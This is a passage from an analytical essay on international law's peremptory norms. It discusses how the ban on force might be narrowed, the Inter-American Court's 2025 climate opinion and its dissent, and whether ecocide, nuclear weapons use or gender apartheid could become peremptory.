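The safest course would be for all 150 states to declare their position together before any of them intervened. Johnston thinks the General Assembly is the most likely place for this, and that a sudden shift like the one in 1945 is more likely to change a peremptory norm than a slow accumulation of cases. A resolution would not create new custom without practice, but it could be enough to withdraw the ban's peremptory rank, since that depends on what states accept rather than what they do.

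Even then, the 150 states would still face the UN Charter's separate ban on force. Johnston argues that narrowing the customary norm would not change the Charter, and that a single member can block a reinterpretation based on the members' agreement and practice. A formal amendment needs ratification by 129 members, or two-thirds, but these must include all five permanent members of the Security Council. Any one of the five could therefore keep the treaty ban in place for everyone.

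### Two real attempts to narrow the ban on force

The best chance to establish a right of humanitarian intervention came in 1999, when NATO bombed Yugoslavia without Security Council authorization to stop the persecution of Albanians in Kosovo. Belgium told the International Court of Justice that the bombing was a lawful humanitarian intervention to protect values that were themselves peremptory. Most of its allies avoided claiming a general right to intervene. In April 2000 the Group of 77, which then had 133 developing countries as members, said that the "so-called 'right' of humanitarian intervention" had no legal basis. Britain has since claimed the right again, including for its strikes on Syria in 2018, but few governments have joined it.

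According to Tladi, the existing ban survived partly because the threshold for changing a peremptory norm is high. But the threshold may have made little difference to humanitarian intervention, because a claim that most states reject would also fail to become ordinary custom. Tladi doubts that the law would have changed even under the ordinary rules.

Self-defence against armed groups is a more serious test. On 21 August 2015 a British drone killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State, in Syria. The prime minister, David Cameron, called the strike lawful self-defence, although Syria had not attacked Britain. Around the same time the United States, Canada, Australia and Turkey told the Security Council that they could act against Islamic State on Syrian territory because Syria was unable or unwilling to stop its attacks. Mexico, Brazil and other states have objected to this reasoning.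 In 2004 the International Court of Justice described self-defence as a response to an attack by another state, but a year later it declined to decide whether large-scale attacks by irregular forces could also justify self-defence.

Whether peremptory rank protects the ban on force depends on what the rank covers. Tladi holds that it strictly limits both new custom and reinterpretation of the Charter. If Johnston is right that the peremptory norm bans only force that is not lawful self-defence, states can enlarge self-defence through ordinary custom, and the norm will permit more force without having changed. Tladi's view gives the ban more protection, but even a small change to the law of self-defence would then need a very large majority. Linderfalk warned in *The Effect of Jus Cogens Norms* (2008), using the ban on force as his example, that most governments would find the full logical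 consequences of peremptory rank unacceptable.

Johnston's account seems closer to how governments behave, since they argue constantly about the limits of self-defence without suggesting that they are changing a peremptory norm. If so, peremptory status protects a norm less than it appears to. In *Entrenching international values through positive law*, De Wet (2019) similarly doubts that peremptory norms in general give much legal protection against erosion. She finds their content either very narrow or very vague.

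### Is it easier to raise the floor than to lower it?

We can call the set of peremptory norms the legal floor. States raise it when they add or widen a prohibition, and lower it when they narrow one or let it lapse.

On Johnston's account, widening a peremptory ban and narrowing one must meet the same formal threshold. It is high enough to exclude norms that may deserve peremptory status. Tladi's examples are the ban on discrimination against women and some rules on protecting the environment. But a state that wants a wider ban can start obeying it at once, because refraining from lawful conduct is lawful, while a state that wants a narrower one has to wait for a very large majority or break the law. Johnston also thinks that when the 1974 definition of aggression covered the sending of armed bands, governments treated this as part of the existing peremptory ban, so they did not have to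 establish its peremptory status separately.

Some of this difference would exist without peremptory rank, because even under ordinary custom the first states to rely on a new permission break the old ban. But two neighbours can contract out of an ordinary ban by treaty, and their treaty is practice that other states may copy. Peremptory rank removes that option and the usual excuses for a breach. It would do so even for a norm with no moral importance, so the difference does not come only from the content of the norms.

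The content of a peremptory norm still matters a great deal to whether it changes. Kleinlein observes that states are unlikely to develop a general practice that contradicts something they consider morally paramount. Few governments, for example, want to make slavery lawful again, whatever the procedure.

Widening one norm can narrow another. During the 1974 negotiations, for example, some states wanted to allow force in support of peoples fighting for self-determination, so a stricter ban on force would have reduced what they thought the right of self-determination allowed. Allowing norms to lapse creates another complication. If 44 withdrawals could end a norm that needed 150 acceptances, removing a norm would be legally easier than establishing one, and the norms would survive mainly because so few governments want to be rid of them.

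### A presumption against change

Kleinlein proposes a presumption against change that would apply to both new norms and new interpretations of old ones. This would help with the problem of lapse, because a court could treat a government's silence as continued acceptance. It would also put the burden of proof on a state that claims a wider right of self-defence.

Kleinlein admits that it is unclear what the presumption rests on. Mehrdad Payandeh, whose 2021 study is one of the few detailed ones on the subject, calls resilience to change an inherent characteristic of peremptory norms. Kleinlein replies that this only restates the presumption. He also finds it unsatisfying to appeal to the rule that states must keep their treaties. In the end he relies on the importance of the norms, arguing that they are the most basic rules of a society, so nobody should expect states to reverse them often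 or quickly.

This is a good prediction about how states behave, but it does little to help a judge decide how much evidence of change is enough. It also fails for any norm that is peremptory without being fundamental. Kleinlein concedes that such norms are possible in theory, because under Article 53, peremptory status depends only on what states accept. He also concludes that the threshold for changing a peremptory norm is high but not categorically different from the threshold for ordinary general law.

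Kleinlein suggests applying the presumption by demanding more evidence of acceptance the further a new reading departs from the established one. Under this approach, self-defence against an armed group that has already carried out a major attack would need less support than self-defence against a state that might build a weapon in ten years. Most lawyers would probably agree with that ranking but would still disagree about how many states would have to accept each claim.

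## Can a regional court create peremptory norms?

A very large majority of the world's states must accept a new peremptory norm. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights can hear cases against only about twenty states, yet it has announced several such norms. Its most ambitious claim, published in July 2025, is that a peremptory norm prohibits human conduct that may irreversibly damage the ecosystems on which life depends.

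### Whom the Court binds

The Court sits in San José, Costa Rica. Its seven judges mainly apply the American Convention on Human Rights, a 1969 treaty that neither the United States nor Canada has joined. A judgment binds only the state in the case. The Court also gives advisory opinions, which any member of the Organization of American States (OAS) may request.

Advisory opinions have authority but lack the binding force of judgments, according to Maria Antonia Tigre's *From Awas Tingni to Advisory Opinion 32/25* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). The Court has claimed that they have "undeniable legal effects". *Finally Some Clarification on the Legal Effects of Advisory Opinions* (Opinio Juris, 2025) explains this by distinguishing formal sources, such as treaties and custom, which create obligations, from material sources, which only influence the law's content. *The Inter-American Court of Human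 Rights and the Climate Emergency*, a summary by CEJIL, which took part in the 2025 proceedings, claims legal effects for every OAS member. Even then, those effects would be limited to the Americas, while a peremptory norm has to bind all states.

### Equality, disappearances and access to justice

In May 2002 Mexico asked the Inter-American Court of Human Rights about the rights of undocumented migrant workers. Weeks earlier, the US Supreme Court had denied back pay to an undocumented worker whose employer had illegally dismissed him for supporting a union. In Advisory Opinion OC-18/03, the Inter-American Court said that migrants have the same labour rights as other workers, whatever their immigration status. It also held that the principle of equality and non-discrimination had become peremptory because the whole legal order rests on it. The Court repeated this finding in 2025, according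 to *Jus Cogens and the Climate Crisis*, a Columbia Law School essay by the law professor Markus Gehring.

The judges cited many treaties and declarations against discrimination. These are good evidence of custom, at least on race, but they do not show that states think no treaty could permit unequal treatment. The Court's norm also covers sex, religion, age, nationality and economic position, while the only forms of discrimination the International Law Commission lists are racial discrimination and apartheid. Governments regularly make treaties that favour some nationalities, for example by letting their citizens travel without visas. The Court would not treat these treaties as void, because it allows reasonable distinctions. The peremptory norm therefore bans only unreasonable distinctions, and judges have to decide which distinctions are unreasonable.

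In *Goiburú v. Paraguay* (2006), the Court held that two more norms are peremptory, the ban on enforced disappearance and the duty to investigate and punish those responsible. Agustín Goiburú, a doctor who opposed the dictator Alfredo Stroessner, disappeared in 1977 after agents abducted him in Argentina. The Court relied on regional and international texts against disappearances, its own earlier judgments and the gravity of the crime. The UN General Assembly did not adopt a worldwide treaty on the subject until three months later. The Commission's list does not name enforced disappearance separately, but it does include crimes against humanity, which cover enforced disappearance when the practice is widespread or systematic.

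Paraguay needed other countries' help to bring Stroessner and his interior minister to trial, because both had fled abroad. The Court said that access to justice is itself a peremptory norm, so states must either prosecute such crimes or cooperate with states that do. It offered hardly any evidence that governments accept this.

Other judges have disagreed about whether access to justice is a peremptory norm. Antonio Cassese, president of the Special Tribunal for Lebanon, said in 2010 that it was. In 2016, in a case about UN sanctions against an Iraqi businessman, the European Court of Human Rights said that the right of access to a court was not peremptory under current international law. If a regional court could create a peremptory norm by declaring one, access to justice would be peremptory in the Americas but not in Europe.

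### The appeal to conscience

Antônio Augusto Cançado Trindade, a Brazilian judge on the Court from 1995 to 2006, did the most to develop this approach. In his separate opinions he argued that international law ultimately comes from a "universal juridical conscience", meaning humanity's shared sense of what justice requires, rather than from the will of states. He thought peremptory norms would keep multiplying as this conscience developed.

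Under the Commission's test, states make peremptory norms and courts identify them. Cançado Trindade would let judges recognize a norm earlier, when treaties and declarations show a moral conviction that governments have not yet fully turned into law. His view has the same weakness as Verdross's 1937 view, because someone still has to decide what conscience requires, and in practice a majority of seven judges decided.

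Gerald Neuman, a Harvard law professor, argued in a 2008 article that the Court gave too little weight to the consent of the states in its own region. The problem is greater for a norm meant to bind states in other regions, which do not elect the Court's judges and cannot appear before it as defendants.

### The climate opinion of 2025

Chile and Colombia asked the Inter-American Court of Human Rights in January 2023 what human rights law requires in the climate emergency. The Court adopted Advisory Opinion OC-32/25 on 29 May 2025 and published it on 3 July. More than 600 participants submitted written observations, and participation was the highest in the Court's history, according to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights (2025). Only nine were states, according to Verfassungsblog's *Climate Change and the Environment at the Inter-American Court of Human Rights* (2026). The others included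 universities, charities and Indigenous communities, whose views do not count as acceptance under the Commission's test.

Paragraphs 287 to 294 deal with the peremptory ban. In them, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights identifies four kinds of conduct that directly cause irreversible effects:

- large-scale, irreversible clearing of primary forests
- widespread destruction of biodiversity, with massive and irreversible loss of species
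- persistent, large-scale pollution of fresh water, the oceans or the atmosphere
- irreversible disruption of natural cycles such as those of carbon and nitrogen, for example through extreme climate change

The Court's main argument uses the principle of effectiveness, under which judges should interpret legal duties so that they achieve their purpose. It has four steps:

1. International law already protects the rights to life, personal integrity, health and non-discrimination, and some of its protections are peremptory.
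2. People cannot enjoy these rights if the planet's ecosystems break down, and there is no other way to secure them.
3. If states cannot fulfil a recognized duty without first fulfilling another, the law must recognize the other duty too.
4. States therefore have a duty not to damage the ecosystem irreversibly, and that duty is peremptory.

The third step may support a duty, but the fourth needs a separate argument about the duty's rank. People cannot enjoy any right without food either, yet few lawyers would call every duty about food supply peremptory. The majority's best answer, in paragraph 290, is that existing peremptory norms would lose their foundation if the law did not absolutely forbid destroying the conditions for life. This is a strong reason for states to accept a new peremptory norm, but it does not show that they have done so. In paragraph 291, the majority concludes that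 the ban is peremptory because it is too important to allow any contrary agreement.

The majority did cite some evidence from states: environmental treaties, General Assembly resolutions, the duty not to cause environmental harm across borders, and efforts to make mass environmental destruction a crime. This material shows growing concern, but the Court did not point to states saying that no treaty could permit such harm. Paragraph 293 also says that the ban has reached a level of universal recognition, but then calls that recognition "emerging". If states are still coming to accept the ban as peremptory, it does not yet have that rank.

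The Court cited the Commission's 2022 conclusions on conflicting treaties and on the duty to cooperate against serious breaches, but in these paragraphs it did not cite the ones on how to identify a peremptory norm. Gehring, who supports the result, agrees that the Court did not follow the Commission's method. He suspects that the Court relied heavily on effectiveness because it was uneasy about the lack of worldwide recognition.

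### The dissent

The Court approved the peremptory ban by four votes to three. I-CONnect's *When Climate Reached the Inter-American Court of Human Rights* describes the issue as central to the judges' disagreement. Rodrigo Mudrovitsch, Eduardo Ferrer Mac-Gregor Poisot, Ricardo Pérez Manrique and Verónica Gómez voted for the ban, and each wrote a concurring opinion. Nancy Hernández López, Humberto Sierra Porto and Patricia Pérez Goldberg wrote partial dissents.

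In *Voto de la Jueza Nancy Hernández López*, the Court's president, Hernández López (2025), agreed that states must act urgently on climate change but found no sign that states as a whole accept a peremptory ban. She pointed out that even the Paris Agreement relies on voluntary commitments and flexible clauses. She also noted that the Court had called for the "progressive recognition" of such a ban in its 2023 judgment in *La Oroya v. Peru*, about pollution from a metal smelter. That call implies that the norm did not yet exist, and the majority identified no change in states' views over the next eighteen months that could have created it.

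Her other arguments are less convincing. She says that environmental law usually weighs harm against other aims and lets states approve some damage, so it is not absolute like the ban on torture. But states could weigh ordinary pollution against other aims and still absolutely forbid massive, irreversible damage. She also treats the absence of universal jurisdiction as evidence against peremptory rank, but self-determination is peremptory and isn't linked to any crime.

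Hernández López proposed treating the duty as *erga omnes*, meaning that any state could enforce it but it would not void treaties. This proposal is more modest and much easier to support with existing law.

### Which treaties would the ban void?

Suppose one country agrees to sell oil to another for thirty years. Burning the oil would add to climate change but would not disrupt the carbon cycle by itself. The ban would affect very few treaties if it covered only agreements that would cause irreversible damage on their own, but it could void much of the world's energy trade if it also covered agreements that contribute to such damage.

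The Court did not choose between these readings. CEJIL prefers a broad one, under which a state cannot justify an agreement if it knows, or should know, that the resulting emissions or environmental harm could have irreversible consequences. CEJIL also says the ban has no exceptions. Few governments would accept this rule for their own energy contracts. Hernández López had warned that declaring the norm too early could have disproportionate legal effects, and the uncertainty over which reading applies is a good example.

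A similar concern applies to the Court's whole list. If judges call many vague or disputed rules peremptory, governments may start to treat the label as a way to stress a rule's importance, and the settled bans could lose some of their force. There is little sign of this so far. For example, no government has begun to defend slavery because the Court called equality peremptory. The more likely harm is that other courts will ignore the Court's newer claims.

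### How states and other courts responded

The International Court of Justice gave its climate opinion on 23 July 2025, twenty days after the Inter-American Court published its own. It found that states owe binding duties *erga omnes* to protect the climate system, but it did not call any of these duties peremptory. Its position is therefore closer to the one Hernández López proposed than to that of the Inter-American Court's majority.

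States had argued the point before the International Court of Justice. According to Gehring, Burkina Faso called climate protection a peremptory obligation, and Vanuatu, Kiribati, Panama and Ghana made related or more tentative claims. El Salvador asked whether the right to a healthy environment was evolving into a peremptory norm. Several other states said that climate norms were not peremptory. Gehring thinks the supporters came from all parts of the world, but he names fewer than a dozen states, none of them European. The Court did not address the question, but the General Assembly had not specifically asked it whether climate norms were peremptory, so its silence is not a rejection. The open disagreement among states, however, is direct evidence against acceptance by a very large majority.

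There is also little sign that governments have since applied the ban to a treaty. The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026. Leaving a treaty cannot free a state from a peremptory norm, but the withdrawal gives little reason to think that the American government accepts one on climate.

Private litigants have been quicker to use the opinion. In September 2025, fifteen young people whose climate case had failed in American courts cited it in a petition against the United States to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights. The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights was considering its own climate opinion in June 2026, when Tigre wrote her essay. If its judges adopted the ban, courts on two continents would support it, but states would not thereby have accepted it.

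### Can judges start the process?

The Inter-American Court's best defence is that someone has to propose a norm before states can accept it. In June 2026 Hernández López, despite her dissent, described the ban as an "invitation" to a conversation about international law. The ban on torture shows how this could work, since governments endorsed its peremptory rank after judges had declared it.

But no government was defending a right to torture when the judges in *Furundžija* made their claim in 1998. On climate, some governments have openly denied that the norms are peremptory, and many more have economies that depend on fossil fuels. The torture example also supports a more limited claim than the Court's 2025 claim. A court may prompt states to accept a norm, but the norm becomes peremptory when they accept it, not when the court announces it.

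National courts could supply some of the missing acceptance, because the Commission counts their decisions as evidence of what states think. Tigre reports that Brazil's highest court relied on one of the Inter-American Court's environmental judgments in 2022. In 2023, Panama's Supreme Court used the Inter-American Court's 2017 advisory opinion when it struck down a copper mining concession. Those decisions concerned prevention, impact assessments and public participation, so they are not evidence of peremptory rank, but they show how national courts could come to rely on a later ruling on the ban.

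Gehring suggests reading the acceptance requirement more flexibly when human survival is at stake. The danger is a good reason to ask states to decide quickly, but not to assume that they have agreed, especially when they disagree about what they would have to give up.

### A peremptory norm for one region

Some lawyers think that a group of states could have peremptory norms of its own. Schücking's 1934 theory, which rested on promises between states, would allow such norms. In 1987 the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights said that members of the Organization of American States recognized a peremptory ban on executing children, but it did not find that the ban then covered people who committed their crimes at seventeen.

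The definition in Article 53 excludes regional peremptory norms, and Tladi concluded in 2019 that state practice did not support them. Nothing seems to prevent a group of states from making a promise like the one Schücking described, but that promise could not void a treaty with an outside state that had never accepted the norm.

Regional peremptory norms would be a reasonable way to understand some of the Court's human rights rulings, such as the duty to punish those responsible for disappearances, but not the climate ban. The majority said that all states must cooperate to end violations, and a regional norm would not bind China, India or the European Union's members, whose emissions also affect the climate in the Americas.

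## Which prohibitions might become peremptory next?

Only states can accept a new peremptory norm, so the most likely candidates are in the texts that governments are negotiating and voting on now. Campaigners want absolute bans on mass destruction of the environment, on the use of nuclear weapons and on regimes that systematically subjugate women. None of these bans is peremptory yet, for different reasons.

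### Ecocide

In 1976 the International Law Commission drafted an article on international crimes by states. Its examples were aggression, colonial rule by force, slavery, genocide, apartheid and massive pollution of the atmosphere or the seas. Many governments disliked the idea that a state could be a criminal, and the Commission dropped the category before it finished its articles on state responsibility in 2001. It kept special rules for serious breaches of peremptory norms, but its examples of such norms did not include protecting the environment.

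The Commission's draft code of crimes by individuals had a similar history. The 1991 version included wilful and severe damage to the environment, while the 1996 version kept environmental damage only as a war crime. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court took the same approach in 1998.

In 2021 a panel of twelve lawyers, which the Stop Ecocide Foundation had convened, proposed a crime that would also apply in peacetime. It defined ecocide as "unlawful or wanton acts" by someone who knows they are substantially likely to cause severe damage to the environment that is also widespread or long-term. The main terms have these meanings:

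- "Unlawful" acts are ones that national or international law already forbids.
- "Wanton" acts may be lawful, but the person recklessly disregards damage that would be clearly excessive compared with the expected social and economic benefits.
- "Severe" damage means very serious harm to any part of the environment, including grave effects on human life or on natural, cultural or economic resources.
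- "Widespread" damage extends beyond a limited area, crosses a border, or affects a whole ecosystem, a whole species or a large number of people.
- "Long-term" damage is irreversible, or nature cannot repair it within a reasonable time.

The damage does not have to happen, because the crime consists in knowingly creating the danger.

This definition would work better for a crime than for a peremptory norm. Suppose two states agree to dam a shared river, and the dam will destroy a wetland. A project that is lawful under their treaty and their own laws could be ecocide only if it is wanton, and to decide that, a judge would have to weigh the loss of the wetland against the benefit of the electricity. The ban on torture involves no such weighing. States could avoid it here by absolutely forbidding only large-scale, irreversible destruction, but that rule would be narrower than ecocide.

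In September 2024, Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa proposed adding ecocide to the Rome Statute. The proposal went to the member states' working group on amendments, and the members had not voted on it by the end of 2025. Adoption would need the votes of two-thirds of them.

National and European law has moved faster. France created an offence called ecocide in 2021, though it is narrower than the panel's definition, and Belgium put ecocide in its new criminal code in 2024. Vietnam, Russia and Ukraine have had ecocide laws for decades, and Ukraine is investigating the 2023 destruction of the Kakhovka dam under its law. A 2024 European Union directive requires heavier penalties for environmental offences that destroy an ecosystem or cause lasting, widespread damage, and its preamble compares some of these offences to ecocide. The Council of Europe adopted a similar convention in 2025. The EU and Council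 of Europe texts mostly punish conduct that already breaks environmental law, so a company with a valid permit is usually safe from prosecution under them.

On the first step of the test, custom requires states to take care to prevent significant harm to other states and to areas beyond national control. A state breaches this duty by being careless, so some serious damage can happen without a breach. It is doubtful that custom also bans severe damage outright, especially damage inside a state's own territory.

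The evidence for the second step is weaker. United Nations records of the debate on the Commission's 2022 list quote a delegate who would have welcomed an environmental norm on it, and The Geneva Observer's *The UN International Law Commission fiddles as the Earth burns* criticizes the list more sharply. Both are arguments for accepting such a norm. In Stop Ecocide's *Preventing Destruction of Nature a Global Legal Duty*, one of the campaign's directors says the Inter-American Court's 2025 climate opinion leaves no doubt that agreements may not permit irreversible damage, but a regional court's advisory opinion cannot settle that for the world. Ecocide therefore passes the first step only in part and fails the second.

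### What the Court decided about nuclear weapons in 1996

The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. In July 1996, the Court found, by eleven votes to three, that neither treaties nor custom contained a comprehensive and universal ban on the weapons as such.

The judges divided seven to seven on the main conclusion, and the president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, broke the tie. The Court concluded that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would "generally" violate the law of armed conflict, but that it could not say whether this would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake.

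Although the vote was tied, at least ten of the fourteen judges thought that using nuclear weapons was generally or always illegal. Three of the seven who voted against the conclusion, Christopher Weeramantry, Mohamed Shahabuddeen and Abdul Koroma, did so because they thought any use would be unlawful.

Some states had argued that the basic rules of humanitarian law were peremptory. The Court called many of these rules "intransgressible", but declined to say whether they were peremptory. It reasoned that it did not need to decide this to answer the Assembly's question, which was whether the rules applied to nuclear weapons.

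The basic rules of humanitarian law are now on the Commission's list of eight peremptory norms, so an agreement to destroy a city with a nuclear weapon would already be void. A specific ban on nuclear weapons would matter most for attacks that might kill few civilians. Britain gave the Court two examples of such attacks, the use of a small nuclear weapon against warships on the high seas or against troops in a thinly populated area.

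### Does non-use show a legal belief?

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Opponents of the weapons told the Court that such long and consistent restraint must reflect a belief that use is illegal. The nuclear-armed states replied that no circumstances justifying use had arisen. The Court found governments "profoundly divided" on the question and could not infer *opinio juris* from the restraint.

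The Court's predecessor had already dealt with a similar argument in the *Lotus* case of 1927. France objected when Turkey prosecuted a French officer over a collision on the high seas, arguing that states rarely brought such prosecutions. The judges replied that abstaining counts towards custom only if states feel a duty to abstain. A government may hold back from using nuclear weapons because it fears retaliation, has no military need for them, or thinks their use would be monstrous. None of these reasons is a belief that the law forbids using them, and governments that practise deterrence openly say they might do so.

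The best newer evidence for a ban comes from the G20, a group of major economies. In 2022 its leaders, including those of six nuclear-armed states, called the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". But they did not call it illegal, and none of the six gave up deterrence. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said in November 2026 that nuclear weapons were becoming more prominent in security doctrines, according to Africanews' *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament* (2026).

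### The treaty of 2017

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans the development, testing, production, possession and use of nuclear weapons, as well as threats to use them. The states at the negotiating conference adopted it in July 2017 by 122 votes to 1, with the Netherlands voting against and one state abstaining. The nuclear-armed states and nearly all their allies had stayed away.

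The treaty entered into force in January 2021. MeteoWeb's *La riunione del TPNW respinge le armi* (2025) lists 73 parties in March 2025. UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026) lists 75 parties and 26 further signatories by the end of November 2026, so only two states had joined in twenty months.

The first review conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026 and was due to end on 4 December with an action plan for the next five years. allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged the remaining states to ratify. The timing was poor because the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals had expired in February without a replacement. UA.News describes this as the first time since 1972 that no binding limits applied.

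The nuclear-armed states and their allies say the treaty ignores the threats that make deterrence necessary, has weak compliance checks, and undermines the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. Supporters reply that it complements the 1968 treaty, which participants repeated at the review conference, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*.

The opponents have also tried to stop the treaty from becoming custom. In 2018 the five permanent members of the Security Council jointly rejected any claim that it contributes to customary law, and NATO's members did the same in 2020. They therefore have a strong case for being persistent objectors. If so, a ban under ordinary custom probably would not bind them, but a peremptory ban would.

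A specific ban on using nuclear weapons fails the first step, because a treaty with 75 parties and organized opposition has not become general law. It fails the second step more clearly, because NATO governments plainly believe that an agreement can allow for nuclear use. Their alliance is based on a treaty and plans for the possible use of nuclear weapons, and Italy, which hosts American ones, did not send observers to the 2025 meeting of the ban treaty's parties.

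### Can a majority without the nuclear powers be "representative"?

The Holy See, a party to the nuclear ban treaty, asked in its *UNGA 77* statement who decides what counts as "very large" or "representative" under the International Law Commission's majority test. It also asked why the test disregards persistent objectors.

Nine states have nuclear weapons. If all nine rejected a ban, the majority accepting it would still be representative if it covered every region, legal system and culture. If their rejection alone made the majority unrepresentative, the states that engage in a practice could always block a ban on it.

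The larger problem is the number of states that rely on the nine nuclear-armed states. NATO has 32 members, three of them nuclear-armed. The other six nuclear powers, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Belarus bring the total to 42. If every other UN member accepted an absolute ban, the majority would be 151 out of 193, or 78 percent. That majority would be hard to call representative because it would leave out the United States, Canada and most of Europe. Far fewer than 151 states have joined the treaty.

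The nine nuclear-armed states also contain almost half of the world's people. This does not matter formally, because the Commission's test counts states, not people, but it would make a claim to speak for the international community less convincing.

Nuclear-armed states could make a better argument at the first step. In its 1969 North Sea judgment, the International Court of Justice said that when a treaty rule becomes custom quickly, the practice must include states whose interests are "specially affected". The nuclear powers seem to qualify, but so do Kazakhstan and Kiribati, where other governments tested their bombs, and both have joined the ban. A nuclear-armed state can also change its view. South Africa built nuclear weapons, later destroyed them, and presided over the ban's 2026 review conference.

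### Gender apartheid

Since the Taliban took power in Afghanistan in 2021, they have barred girls from secondary school and women from universities and most jobs. Afghan women and their supporters call this gender apartheid and want the planned convention on crimes against humanity to name it as a crime. States would negotiate it from draft articles that the International Law Commission finished in 2019.

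Negotiations are still at an early stage. According to the International Commission of Jurists (2026), a human rights organization, a preparatory committee met in January 2026 and will meet again for four days in 2027. The conference will take place over three weeks in 2028 and three more in 2029. *Will the Crimes Against Humanity Convention Address Disability?* (Lord, McInnes and colleagues, 2026) counts 64 proposed amendments. The General Assembly's legal committee discussed the conference in October 2026, and *ICJ and Partners Call for Inclusive Civil Society Participation in Negotiations* (Velez, 2026) reports that campaign groups were still seeking a role in the talks.

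*Support Is Growing in the Push to Recognize Gender Apartheid* (Anderson, 2026) lists fourteen governments that back the proposal, including Australia, Brazil, Mexico, the Philippines and Spain. One of the fourteen is Afghanistan, whose UN mission still represents the government that the Taliban overthrew. Canada, Germany, Britain and others want to add forced marriage but have not backed adding gender apartheid.

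The July 2026 draft includes gender apartheid, which Anderson presents as a sign of recognition. But according to the United Nations' *Proposals for amendments*, the text for negotiation combines the Commission's articles with a compilation of amendments proposed by governments. A proposal can be in the compilation even if most states oppose it.

Uruguay's *Draft amendments to the articles of the International Law Commission* would define the crime as inhumane acts committed within an institutionalized regime in which one gender group systematically oppresses and dominates another, with the intention of maintaining that regime. The wording closely follows the Rome Statute's definition of apartheid but omits the requirement that the acts be similar in character to other crimes against humanity, so it would cover more conduct than the racial crime. Uruguay also adds "gendered group" to the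 definition of apartheid, which means the same regime would fall under both definitions.

Supporters of a gender apartheid charge argue that the existing crime of persecution does not fully describe a system of government built on domination. Gender persecution covers the severe denial of rights to women, and in July 2025 the International Criminal Court issued warrants for two Taliban leaders on that charge. An apartheid charge would focus on the regime and the people who maintain it. Karima Bennoune, a law professor, argued in a 2022 article that the apartheid framework would also oblige other governments to stop supporting such a system, as they eventually did with South Africa.

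Opponents reply that the crime of persecution is enough, or that the new crime is too vague. Gennarini (2026) reports the January debate in *UN prepares to define new "gender crimes"*, written for a group that opposes the proposal. Burundi said that not all inequalities amount to crimes against humanity. Iraq, speaking for itself and fifteen other states, insisted that gender can mean only the two biological sexes, and Namibia wanted to keep the Rome Statute's definition.

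Burundi's concern is fair, because many countries have unequal laws on marriage or inheritance. The requirement of a systematic attack on civilians should exclude most of those laws, although Uruguay would do better to restore the missing words. The dispute over "gender" is less of an obstacle than it seems, because even a definition limited to two sexes would cover the Taliban's rules, which discriminate between men and women.

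Adding gender apartheid to the draft convention's list of crimes against humanity would not by itself make the ban on gender apartheid peremptory. The draft's preamble recalls that the ban on crimes against humanity is peremptory, but the list would bind only the convention's parties, while the peremptory norm covers only what states in general accept as a crime against humanity. According to United Nations records, a Dutch delegate said that the Rome Statute's definition of these crimes largely reflects customary international law. That definition includes gender persecution but not gender apartheid.

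A separate ban on gender apartheid therefore fails the first step. Much of the conduct is persecution, so it may already fall under the peremptory ban on crimes against humanity. If so, an agreement to help the Taliban enforce the worst of their rules could already be void.

### How the older bans looked at a similar stage

| Ban | Support | Main reservation or objection |
|---|---|---|
| Slave trade, 1815 | A declaration by eight European powers | Each government kept the right to choose when to end it |
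| War, 1928 | Fifteen signatories, and about sixty parties by 1939 | Several governments reserved a broad right of self-defence |
| Apartheid, 1973 | 91 votes to 4, with 26 abstentions | The provisions on crimes and trials |
| Nuclear weapons, 2026 | 75 parties to the 2017 treaty | The ban itself |
| Ecocide, 2024 | A proposal by three states | No vote yet |
| Gender apartheid, 2026 | Fourteen governments, by Anderson's count | Vagueness, and the meaning of "gender" |

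The nuclear ban has much more formal support than the ban on the slave trade had in 1815, but its opponents reject more of it. The governments that abstained on the Apartheid Convention in 1973 did not defend apartheid, whereas the nuclear powers defend deterrence and are spending heavily to renew their arsenals.

States that had engaged in the banned conduct had generally given it up or begun to deny it by the time the older bans became peremptory. South Africa was the main exception, and it was almost alone. The Taliban are in a similar position, since they openly defend their rules but few governments defend the full system. No government says it favours ecocide, but many defend the mining, drilling and forest clearing that could count as ecocide.

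Of the three candidates, a ban on gender apartheid is probably the closest to becoming peremptory, because states could widen an existing peremptory norm instead of creating a new one. But it is unlikely to become peremptory before the conference ends in 2029. The ban on apartheid became peremptory about three decades after apartheid began, and the ban on the slave trade took a century and a half after the 1815 declaration.

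### Does the threshold keep out norms that deserve to be in?

Tladi thinks it does. His examples of excluded norms concern gender discrimination and the environment, and are close to two of these candidates. He contrasts these norms with the ban on piracy, which he thinks has its status mainly for historical reasons.

The current set of peremptory norms partly reflects history. But a ban on gender discrimination faces disagreement about what equality requires, as well as a high threshold for acceptance by states. The 1979 convention on discrimination against women has 189 parties, and many have entered reservations to its central articles, often on marriage and family law. A lower threshold would bind these governments to a rule they have openly refused in part.

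A lower threshold would also make it easier to weaken existing norms. Tladi welcomes the resistance to change when governments try to widen the right of self-defence. It would be difficult to design a test that admits an environmental ban with moderate support but excludes an equally supported new exception to the ban on force, unless someone judges which change is better.

The Commission is unlikely to take on that role soon. Tladi (2024) recounts in *The UN ILC's Draft Conclusions on the Peremptory Norms* that a minority of governments stopped the General Assembly from even taking note of the 2022 conclusions at its first attempt, mainly because the list included self-determination. He expects the Commission to become more cautious about sensitive subjects as a result. Governments that object to listing a right the Commission had called peremptory for decades would probably object more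 strongly to listing a ban on ecocide or nuclear weapons.

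## Do changes in peremptory norms reflect moral discovery or power?

Slavery, apartheid, aggressive war and torture were all once lawful, and now no treaty can permit them. People may have come to see that these practices are wrong, or influential states may have wanted them banned. The International Law Commission's remark that the values behind peremptory norms "are not static and may evolve over time" is compatible with both explanations, because values can change when people learn something or when different people take charge. According to Tladi, the Commission's members disagreed about whether such values change at all. They settled on the remark's wording and called it "impractical" to specify the values.

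### Discovery

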